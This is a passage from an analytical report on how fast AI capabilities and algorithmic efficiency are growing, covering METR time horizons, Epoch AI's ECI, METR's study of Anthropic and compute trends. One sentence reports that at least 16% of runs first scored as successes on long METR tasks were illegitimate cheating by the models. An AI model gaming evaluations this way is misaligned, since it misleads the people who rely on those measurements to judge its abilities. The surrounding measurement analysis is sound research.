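| Gundlach and colleagues, prices | GPQA Diamond score | 35 prices of open-weight models | April 2024–November 2025 | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× |
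| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined benchmark score | Leading models, with k from 12 LLaMA models | To late 2025 | 6× | 1× to 50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | METR time horizon | Models with measured horizons | Not given | 3.6× | 2.0× to 37× |
| Epoch AI | Not specified | Not specified | Recent years | 3× | Not given |

Tadepalli combines four estimates into a single rate of 2.5× a year, with a range of 1.5× to 7.5×. The price estimate gets half the weight. The other three get a sixth each: the 2024 halving time, a similar estimate for image recognition, and the part of the experimental gains that doesn't depend on scale. That last estimate is only 1.09× a year, and leaving it out would raise the combined rate to 3.0×.

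### Same loss, different efficiency

The choice of target can change the answer. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released eight months apart, have almost the same pretraining loss, and Epoch AI's compute estimates for them are close, at 2.7 × 10^25 and 3.3 × 10^25 operations. But IT之家 reports from Kaplan's charts that they score 130 and 140 on Anthropic's version of ECI.

Judged by loss, then, efficiency did not improve at all. Judged by benchmarks, it improved about tenfold. The value of k above implies that ten times as much compute is worth about nine ECI points, so the small increase in compute explains less than one of the ten points gained. (This treats Anthropic's points as the same size as Epoch AI's.)

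A tenfold gain is in line with other evidence. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can reason step by step before answering, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Epoch AI researchers that the switch to reasoning models was equivalent to using ten times as much pretraining compute. Reasoning models also cost much more to run. Estimates based on training compute include the whole gain but leave out this running cost, which is included in estimates based on benchmark prices.

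### Byrnes's critique

Several of these figures are close to 3× a year, and Tadepalli takes the similarity between training and running costs as agreement. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, considers it a coincidence. He gives a different explanation for each of three figures: the eight-month halving time, the 3× from prices, and the "~4x/year" that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025.

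Byrnes's argument about the halving time relies on the finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. Byrnes accepts that prices have fallen but attributes most of the fall to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one. As the largest models improve, the small models trained on their output improve too, so the price of obtaining a given score falls even if training the large models has not become more efficient.

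Byrnes suspects that Amodei's figure counts some progress twice. Suppose a company uses its chips at 60% of their top speed, then buys more and drops to 40% because the larger system is harder to coordinate. If its engineers get back to 60%, they may record a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. But an outsider comparing the two years would see only that the company has more chips, so multiplying the growth in chips by 1.5 would overstate the total progress.

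Byrnes estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, apart from the Transformer and the better balance of model size and data, add up to less than 10×, or about 30% a year. The estimate also excludes better data, hardware-specific engineering, longer context windows and reinforcement learning, all of which Byrnes considers important.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat cost $73 seven years later. Byrnes offers a rough split of that 600-fold saving, and adding its parts one at a time gives very different rates:

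| What counts as progress | Saving over seven years | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Learning algorithm | 5× | 1.3× |
| Also better data | 40× | 1.7× |
| Also hardware-specific engineering | 100× | 1.9× |
| Also cheaper hardware | 600× | 2.5× |

The split is guesswork, and Byrnes presents it as one that would fit the argument. It still shows how two people could compare the same two models and report rates of 1.3× and 1.9× for "algorithmic progress".

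Byrnes revised some of the numbers in response to comments, and in February raised the estimate of gains since 2018 from 3×–5× to 10×. One commenter had pointed out that DeepSeek's way of dividing a model into specialised parts includes refinements that Gundlach and colleagues didn't count.

Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant 4× as the current rate, with slower progress earlier. Byrnes rejects this reading because 4× a year for seven years would be 16,000×, and he thinks Amodei's view must imply at least 3,000× even with a slower start. The commenters seem to be right, because Amodei gave a rate of 1.68× for 2020 and said that it had probably sped up significantly. If the rate held at 1.68× for two years and then rose steadily from 2020 to reach 4× in 2025, the total gain would be only about 330×.

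### Anthropic's claim that algorithms dominate

Kaplan wrote on 4 December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent gain came from better algorithms and not only from more compute, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*.

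Their evidence was that most of the year's Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, together with the charts of loss and capability. This evidence is indirect but supports the claim. If a Claude model's training compute rose from 2.7 × 10^25 operations in June 2024 to 10^26 in April 2026, it grew 2.0× a year. If the model also kept up with ECI's 14 points a year, the same nine points per tenfold increase imply an efficiency gain of about 16× a year, and algorithms would account for 80% of the progress. If compute grew 5× a year instead, the figures would be 6.6× and 54%. Estimates like the one in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* will therefore be too low if public figures overstate the compute of recent models.

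Anthropic did not publish a rate of efficiency growth, compute figures for individual models, or a breakdown of the gains by algorithms, data and reinforcement learning. The statement also doesn't cover every model. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but acknowledges that the company can't see their data.

Kaplan's claim also seems to reverse an older finding by Ho and colleagues, who attributed 60% to 95% of the improvement in their data to scaling and 5% to 40% to algorithms. This difference does not by itself show that algorithmic progress has accelerated since 2023, because Ho and colleagues measured prediction loss and excluded post-training, where many of the recent gains occurred. The share due to algorithms also rises if a company's compute grows more slowly while algorithms keep improving at the same pace.

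### The labels

"Exponential" fairly summarises the average gain from 2012 to 2023. Efficiency multiplied many times over, and the halving time did not lengthen as linear growth would require. But the smooth curve comes from the formula, and the experiments suggest that much of the gain came from one design change whose value grew with compute. Under the proposed scheme, the shape is undetermined and could be subexponential, exponential or superexponential. After 2023, no series uses one method for long enough to identify a shape.

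The change in pace is also undetermined. Going from 3× to 6× a year would be a rate ratio of 1.6, just enough for "accelerated". But Epoch AI's researchers published both figures in December 2025 for overlapping periods, so the difference reflects how they measured efficiency. Amodei's two figures, 1.68× and 4×, give a higher ratio of 2.7, but Amodei says the 1.68× left out improvements in running models efficiently on hardware, which the 4× may include.

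Even if the methods matched, the estimates would be too uncertain to support a label. If we treat the baseline of 2.7× a year from 2012 to 2023 as exact, the range of the price estimate gives rate ratios from 0.43 to 1.9, and the range of the benchmark estimate gives ratios from 0 to 4. Both ranges include a slowdown, no change and an acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* dates a speed-up in capability to April 2024, but faster growth in compute could have caused it rather than faster gains in algorithmic efficiency.

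This is the most serious gap in the data for scenarios in which AI speeds up its own development. Tadepalli models whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and people, and finds that it could in 49% of simulations. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about that outcome, compared with 24% for knowing all the other inputs. A scenario writer who needs a number now could use Tadepalli's range of 1.5× to 7.5× a year and check whether the story still works at both ends.

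AI companies could produce a much better series at modest cost. Once a year, a company could train models at two or three sizes with both its current method and the previous year's, then publish the compute each method needed to reach the same scores. Comparing sizes would show how much of the gain depends on scale, and repeating the test with the same rules would give the two comparable rates needed to assign a label.

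## Labelling measures of AI capability

The efficiency estimates are only as reliable as the capability measures they use, mainly METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's ECI. In November 2026, METR added a third kind of evidence, using Anthropic's private version of ECI to estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A task's length is the time that skilled professionals need to complete it. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

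Each AI model attempts every task several times, and the success curve that METR fits to its results can be written as

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When t = h, p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is shorter, at h × (1/4)^(1/β).

METR groups closely related tasks into families and weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so 16 similar tasks count as much as four unrelated ones. To get a confidence interval, it redraws families, tasks and attempts at random and refits the curve each time. Finally, it fits the trend line to the logarithms of the leading horizons.

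METR published its first results in March 2025. The time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. The OECD's scenarios start from this doubling rate.

### Faster growth from a new set of tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1 of its task set, with 228 tasks instead of 170. The number of tasks that would take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR has timed people on only 5 of those 31 and relies on estimates for the rest. METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models on the new tasks and found a faster recent trend. The table gives doubling times, with 95% intervals where METR publishes them.

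| Models released | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Growth per year under version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

(For the first row METR had to keep its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.)

The new tasks lowered the measured horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper even though the models hadn't changed.

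If we take the 196-day trend as the baseline and treat it as exact, the rate ratio for models since 2023 is 1.2 (range 0.9 to 1.5) on the old tasks and 1.5 (range 1.2 to 1.8) on the new ones. Both are undetermined under the proposed cut-offs, but the central estimate moves from well inside "continued" to the edge of "accelerated". The baseline also includes the recent years, which pulls both ratios towards 1, so a comparison with 2019 to 2022 alone would give higher ratios.

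The new doubling time falls inside the old interval. METR warns that this is not very reassuring, because the interval reflects how the estimate might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share most of theirs. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new set is better overall.

### Where the tasks run out

By early 2026 few tasks in the set were too hard for the newest models, so a handful of results could change the estimates substantially. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, gives the public frontier an interval of 5 to 61 hours around that figure and an 80% horizon of about an hour and a half.

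Those two horizons imply that β is about 0.67. The same curve then predicts success on 20% of tasks that take a person 96 hours. METR has no task longer than 30 hours, so there are no data to hold that end of the curve in place, and small changes elsewhere can swing it. In March 2026 METR tried several such changes on Opus 4.6:

| Analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
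| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
| Correction for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5 h 20 min |

The second row is counterintuitive because giving the model extra successes shortens its 50% horizon. The standard curve approaches 100% success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures on them make the fitted slope gentler, and the curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper, so the 50% horizon falls by a quarter while the 80% horizon almost doubles to more than two hours.

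The third row corrects for a different bias. METR finds that 80% of its estimated task lengths are within a factor of four of the true length, and 80% of individual human times within a factor of three. With errors this large, the longest task lengths are mostly overestimates, so a model that can do those tasks looks more capable than it is. METR stresses that the size of this correction is very uncertain and could be anything from zero to 60%.

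Opus 4.6 did unusually well on the five public tasks from RE-Bench, the machine-learning test. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the drop on private tasks mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The highest value in the table is 2.2 times the lowest. That gap is about as large as the increase in horizon from Claude Opus 4.5 (5 hours 20 minutes when version 1.1 came out) to Opus 4.6. The long-run trend changes much less. Using the lowest value instead of the highest would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 4.7 months to 5.5.

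Cheating adds a further upward bias. According to Metavert, METR found on review that at least 16% of the runs first scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate. Commenters on the forum post *METR Time Horizons* had also noticed that the 50% horizon was pulling away from the 80% horizon after years in which the two moved together. One commenter took this as a sign that noise had inflated the latest 50% figures, and METR's analysis of the slope offers a plausible explanation of how it could. Joel Becker of METR admitted to being "increasingly nervous" about the measurements, according to Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure*.

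On 8 May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. For a model at that level, the chart can show little more than that the model is beyond the measurable range. METR had said in January that it was working on harder tasks. In early September, however, version 1.1 was still current, the log had no entry after May, and Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 had no published horizon.

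The time horizon therefore gets the label "exponential or steeper" from 2019 to early 2026. Its change in pace is undetermined, and it has no label after May 2026. If METR introduces a new task set, it will also have to run some older models on it. Otherwise nobody could tell a change in AI progress from a change in the tasks.

### How ECI puts different tests on one scale

ECI has no such upper limit, because Epoch AI can keep adding harder benchmarks. The model behind it gives every AI model a capability C and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a:

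ln(score / (1 − score)) = a × (C − D)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has.

To see how benchmarks are joined, suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 50% on the first and 20% on the second. The 50% score means the model's capability equals the first benchmark's difficulty, and the 20% score means the second benchmark is 14 points harder. Models tested only on the second benchmark can then be placed on the same scale as models tested only on the first. A model 14 points better than the original would score 80% on the first benchmark and 50% on the second, so the second can still measure improvement as scores on the first approach their ceiling.

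This comparison is most vulnerable to errors in the scores of the model that links the two benchmarks. If that model's 20% on the second benchmark should have been 25%, the second benchmark would be only 11 points harder than the first, and every later model measured on the second alone would fall by 3 points, or about two and a half months of progress at the current rate. With dozens of benchmarks and many models in common, most such errors average out.

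Anthropic's version of the index, often called AECI, covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Few scores connect the internal tests to Epoch AI's public ones, so scores on the two indexes aren't directly comparable. It is safer to use slopes within a single index.

### The label for ECI

ECI scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The ratio of these rates is 2.3, well above 1.5. But Epoch AI publishes no uncertainty interval for either rate, and the ratio doesn't strictly compare two periods, because the 6-point rate is for a type of model rather than a period.

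Epoch AI's earlier analysis compared the rates of progress before and after April 2024. Its 90% interval for the ratio of the two rates is 1.3 to 3.1, which includes values on both sides of 1.5, so the label is undetermined. "Accelerated" is still the most likely answer. With a recent rate of 14 points a year, the ratio would fall to 1.5 only if the older rate were 9.3, and both of Epoch AI's estimates of the older rate (6 and 8.3) are lower. The trend has been linear since September 2024, but it bends upwards over the whole series.

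### METR's study of Anthropic

Epoch AI can only score models that the public can use. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also covers models that Anthropic had not released. METR's staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. According to long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for internal models and data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount and spending on AI agents, and they interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic withheld a few items as too sensitive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data.

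The ratio of 1.9 quoted earlier, with its 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, is the slope of AECI for Anthropic's models since October 2025 divided by the slope before. Based on everything it saw, METR also thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

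Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds two further results from the same study. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. The cut-offs treat these figures quite differently:

| Estimate | Rate ratio | Range | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Accelerated, but only just |
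| AECI, other analysis choices | Varies | 1.1 to 2.9 | Undetermined |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 | 1.3 to 3 | Undetermined |
| AECI, all developers | 1.4 | Not given | No label |

The label in the first row depends, as noted earlier, on how METR rounded the lower end.

The wider range is better suited to a scenario. METR's "would not be surprised" is looser than a 95% interval, but reasonable alternative analyses of the benchmarks give values as low as 1.1. The formal interval therefore evidently leaves out much of the uncertainty about how to analyse them. So the label for Anthropic is "undetermined", although an acceleration is much more likely than not. None of METR's variants shows a slowdown.

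Unreleased models matter a great deal here. When Anthropic first fitted two lines to its index, for Mythos Preview in April 2026, the ratio was 1.9 with the break at Opus 4.5 and 4.3 with the break at Opus 4.6. The estimate depends heavily on a single result, since moving the break by one model more than doubles it. The next release, Opus 4.7, didn't repeat that result. It was only 1.0 point above the older trend of 13.6 points a year, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead, according to Anthropic's figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*.

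The post itself suggests that Mythos Preview may simply have been a much bigger model, trained with perhaps 10^27 operations, in which case the jump could be temporary. Two later pieces of evidence count against this explanation but don't rule it out. Kaplan says most of the year's Claude models stayed below 10^26 operations, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

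A one-off jump would also leave later models on a line parallel to the old one. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR's data include three newer internal models, whose training finished between July and October. thezvi argues that the public models alone would fit a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, but that the internal models rule it out. Recent additions raised the estimate from 1.7, which Anthropic had published with its Haiku 5.5 model, to 1.9.

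According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two possible explanations for why adding other companies' models lowers the ratio from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case 1.9 would overestimate its real acceleration. Or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models are, in which case the combined ratio would be less informative about Anthropic.

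METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says the figure is very uncertain. If AI caused 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without it, which would count as "continued". METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began.

Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to verify and promised the company's own analysis. METR's team did not fully agree among themselves, and METR says the public has to trust its judgement more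 than it should.

METR also lists reasons why the estimate could be too high or too low, in a summary reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. It may be too high because AECI concentrates on tasks with checkable answers, and because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has at times understated growth in real-world effects.

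The slow-baseline problem is the most serious for a label because it changes the denominator of the ratio. If the true earlier rate were 30% higher, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to 1.5.

### Two changes, a year apart

Epoch AI dates the change it found to September 2024, and METR dates its own to October 2025. The two findings are compatible because they concern different models. Epoch AI follows the best public model from any company, scored mostly on public tests. METR follows one company, includes its unreleased models and uses mainly internal tests. Benjamin Todd suggests, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that AI help for researchers was probably too small to explain Mythos Preview by itself, so the two changes may also have different causes.

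METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so it covers most of the period after Epoch AI's break. That would explain why Anthropic's older trend of 13.6 points a year is so close to Epoch AI's current trend of 14. A rate 1.9 times Anthropic's older trend would be about 26 points a year. If points on the two indexes are roughly the same size, Anthropic's internal frontier gained about 12 points more in a year than the public trend would imply.

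Such a gap should soon make ECI bend upwards as Anthropic releases its best models, unless it holds them back for longer and longer. The bend may already have started without being visible in the two-year average, which reacts slowly. If the rate had risen from 11 to 17 points a year halfway through the period, the average would still be 14, but the rate ratio would be 1.5. If ECI is still rising by 14 points a year at the end of 2027, the most likely explanations will be that Anthropic had been catching up with its competitors or that its internal tests exaggerated the gain.

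Until then, "accelerated since 2024" and "accelerated since 2025" are separate claims with different baselines. Multiplying 2.3 by 1.9 to get a total speed-up of more than fourfold would be a mistake, because the 2.3 figure covers the whole public frontier and the 1.9 figure covers only one company.

### Do the benchmarks reflect real work?

All these series rely on tasks with clear answers. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports METR's warning that the acceleration may not extend to "messy" tasks, which are harder to define. METR's guide to its time horizons says that AI does worse on messier tasks, and that its results fall substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks. The guide also says that the human times come from people new to the problem, so a two-hour task is one a new hire could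 do in two hours, and someone who knew the code would usually be faster.

These gaps lower the level of capability that a horizon represents, but they distort the growth rate only if they widen or narrow over time. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at very different levels, which suggests that clean tasks can be a fair guide to the shape of progress even where they exaggerate how much AI can do. They may be a worse guide to a change in pace, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can score the answer. A company that expands its use could speed up progress on benchmarks much more than on other work.

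METR has tried to measure real work directly, in randomised trials that compare software developers working with and without AI. Models from early 2025 slowed experienced open-source developers down. Newer models appear to speed developers up, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). METR now considers the method unreliable, however, because some developers declined to take part or withheld some of their work, and it believes the true benefit was probably larger than it measured. The two trials show an improvement, but a change from a negative effect to a positive one has no meaningful rate ratio, so this report does not label progress on real work.

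Surveys suggest far larger effects. In February 2026 the median Anthropic researcher reported being twice as productive with Opus 4.6, and Todd gives a geometric mean of 4 times for Mythos Preview. By October, answers to informal polls on the company's chat system averaged about 12 times for its best internal model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because respondents put little effort into their answers. Todd is also sceptical of the earlier answers, since a previous METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

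Even accurate poll answers wouldn't show that the company progresses 12 times as fast. Suppose AI made 55% of the work 12 times faster and left the other 45% unchanged, perhaps because researchers still had to wait for experiments to finish. The whole job would then take about half as long, and most of that time would go into the work AI had not sped up. The poll result and METR's estimate of a twofold speed-up could therefore both be right.

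## Deciding when a series cannot carry a label, and combining those that can

Most of the changes in pace examined so far were labelled undetermined, but for different reasons. A wide interval may narrow as companies release more models. If a test is too easy for the best models, however, results from new models won't settle the label. A record of labels therefore needs to give the reason for each one.

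### Five reasons to withhold a label

The verdict is "undetermined" if any of these is true:

- The series has too few independent points or covers too short a time.
- The interval of the rate ratio crosses a cut-off.
- Another reasonable start date or definition gives a different label.
- The measure has reached its limit.
- Developers have not disclosed the recent values, so outsiders have had to guess them.

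A line fits any two points exactly, which leaves no scatter to estimate the error from, so each period needs at least three independent points. With only three, the 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the slope, compared with 1.96 with many points, so it will almost certainly cross a cut-off.

The baseline's start date affects even the best-supported change, the slowdown in chip sales since 2023. Moving that date back to mid-2022 raises the rate ratio from 0.51 to 0.74, and a ratio of 0.74 counts as "continued".

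How a series is defined can matter even more. Epoch AI finds that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. On a logarithmic scale, the fastest rate is about three times the slowest, so someone who switched levels between periods could report a large acceleration or slowdown even if neither rate had changed.

A measure at its limit can't show further progress. METR's time horizon has reached its limit, because its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A percentage can reach its limit quickly. According to Epoch AI, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. At that growth rate it would reach 100% in another three months, so the growth rate has to fall whatever happens to AI.

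Guessed values distort a trend most at the end of a series, where each point has the most influence on the slope. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's training compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor, while a model that continued the earlier GPT trend would have needed 10^27 operations. Whether OpenAI's training runs seemed to be growing or shrinking in 2025 therefore depended on an outside estimate for one model.

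### Reinforcement-learning compute

Claims that compute for reinforcement learning is growing extremely fast rest largely on one comparison. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* traces it to a chart from OpenAI's announcement of o3, which shows o3 with ten times the training compute of o1. The presenters didn't explain the compute axis. Epoch AI infers that it covers only reinforcement learning, because a version of o1 with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute already scores about 25% on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. A model with so little total training compute could hardly score that high.

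The yearly rate implied by this step depends on how long the step took. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, and a tenfold increase every four months is 1,000× a year. If the step took three months, the rate would be 10,000× a year, and if it took five, about 250×. Hobbs and colleagues give 10× a year in their text, although a note to their chart puts the two releases four months apart.

Estimates for three other models don't settle the matter. Reinforcement learning took about 6 × 10^23 operations for DeepSeek-R1, 10^23 for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 10^20 for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The total fell more than a thousandfold from the first release to the last. Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on solutions written by other reasoning models, which probably explains why they needed so little reinforcement learning.

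Reinforcement learning compute couldn't have kept growing 1,000× a year anyway, because it is part of total training compute. DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning used about 2.2 OOMs less compute than the largest training runs, which used 10^26 operations. If reinforcement learning compute grew by 3 OOMs a year and total compute by 0.6, the gap would close in 2.2/(3 − 0.6) years, or 11 months. After that, both would grow at the same rate.

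Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, also expects the rapid growth to end soon. Ord finds that compute for reinforcement learning typically has to increase 10,000-fold to give the same benefit as a 100-fold increase in compute for running a model. Companies could afford such increases only because they started from a very low base.

More recent evidence is indirect. In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), an executive at Scale AI, which helps AI companies train their models, said that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. But that is one supplier's workload, and it can't be converted into operations, so the series is undetermined.

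### Agentic inference capacity

Inference means running a trained model, and agentic inference capacity is the number of requests that the world's AI chips could serve at once while models carry out long tasks. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports that this capacity grew 4.6× between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, while the chips' raw speed in 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6×.

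The Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 4.2× to 5.1× for its estimate that total AI chip capacity grew 4.6× in a year. In its simulation, each request starts with 262,000 tokens in memory and adds about 1,000. Performance therefore depends on memory and data transfer as well as arithmetic, and one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can match eight older H200s.

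The narrow interval covers only uncertainty about how many chips of each kind companies sold. Two dates can't distinguish linear from exponential growth, and there is no earlier period to compare with. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated inference capacity in May, before Epoch AI launched the index behind the 4.6× figure, so joining the two estimates could make a change in method look like a change in capacity. Someone who used 2.6× as the baseline and 4.6× as the recent rate would get a rate ratio of 1.6 and report an acceleration, even though both figures describe the same chips in the same year.

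Real performance may also have grown less than calculated performance. In a test with the Kimi K3 model, GB300 chips achieved about half their calculated throughput. GB300 and the closely related B300 provide 47% of total capacity, so if only they fall short by half, growth was about 3.5×. If every chip falls short by half, the growth rate stays the same.

Epoch AI expects growth to slow. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity as those sold in the same quarter a year earlier. If sales keep growing at that rate, total capacity will eventually grow 3.3× a year. The rate ratio would then be 0.78, which still falls under the label "continued".

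Short series can produce very high growth rates. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month. At that pace, spending would grow 4,096-fold in a year, so the figure reflects a surge and can't support a long-term label.

### Time horizons outside software

Hobbs and colleagues list doubling times for seven kinds of task, taken from METR's 2025 comparison of time horizons across fields. The last column gives the equivalent yearly growth.

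| Field and benchmark | 50% time horizon | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 741 minutes | 2.5 months | 28× |
| Mathematics (Mock AIME) | 119 minutes | 2.9 months | 18× |
| Computer use (OSWorld) | 1.8 minutes | 4 months | 8× |
| Web navigation (WebArena) | 2.5 minutes | 5 months | 5.3× |
| Simulated robotics (RLBench) | 1.8 minutes | 6 months | 4× |
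| Software (METR's tasks) | 137 minutes | 7 months | 3.3× |
| Driving (Tesla FSD) | 93 minutes | 20 months | 1.5× |

Hobbs and colleagues don't state how many models each rate is based on, and they give no intervals. They say only that most of the figures outside software use fewer data points. If the computer-use rate came from five models released over two years, with the same scatter of 0.3 OOM as in the earlier examples, its 95% range would be 1.5× to 44× a year, wide enough to include every other rate in the table.

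Some of the benchmarks are also poorly suited to measuring long horizons. The median OSWorld task takes a person about 112 seconds, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, so a horizon of 1.8 minutes is already close to the median task length. After four more doublings, the horizon would be 29 minutes, and few if any tasks would be long enough to check it. GPT-5 answers 86% of GPQA Diamond questions correctly, so estimating the length at which a leading model would fail half the time requires extrapolating beyond the length of most of the questions.

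In the table, computer use improves faster than software. This seems to conflict with *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, in which the podcaster Dwarkesh asks why progress on computer use has been so slow. Both could be right, because computer use starts from a horizon 76 times shorter than software's. Even at the table's rates, it would need nearly five years to catch up with software.

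The missing intervals alone are enough to make all the horizons outside software undetermined. The similarity that METR found between fields doesn't show whether progress in any of them has sped up.

### Effective compute

Growth rates can be multiplied when one input makes another more productive. If training compute grows 5× a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3×, effective compute grows 15× a year, or 0.70 + 0.48 = 1.18 orders of magnitude. A developer that kept using last year's methods would need 15 times last year's compute to match this year's model.

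The product can double-count when part of the efficiency gain comes from larger scale. With five times as much compute, the unchanged Transformer in the earlier example becomes about 5^0.35, or 1.76, times as efficient relative to an LSTM. Effective compute then grows 5 × 1.76 = 8.8×, which correctly measures how much more compute an LSTM would need.

The mistake is in converting that figure into capability. The estimate that ten times as much compute is worth about nine ECI points comes from Transformers, so it already includes their better use of scale. It gives a gain of about 6 points for a fivefold increase in compute. Applying it to 8.8× counts the same advantage twice and gives a gain of between 8 and 9 points.

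This overlap can also distort forecasts. If the 3× efficiency gain includes 1.76× from scale, only 1.7× comes from other improvements. If compute growth fell to 2.4× a year, the gain from scale would fall to 1.36× and total efficiency growth to 2.3×. Effective compute would then grow 5.6× a year, whereas multiplying 2.4 by 3 would give 7.2×.

Reinforcement learning can be counted twice too. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* attributes o1's improvement over GPT-4o to a new training method rather than a lot more training compute, so that improvement counts as efficiency. Later increases in reinforcement learning are harder to classify. Using ten times as much reinforcement learning would multiply DeepSeek-R1's total training compute by 2.5, but would raise Llama-Nemotron Ultra's by only about 2%. Almost any resulting improvement in Llama-Nemotron Ultra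 would therefore look like better algorithms, and a separate factor for reinforcement-learning compute would count it again.

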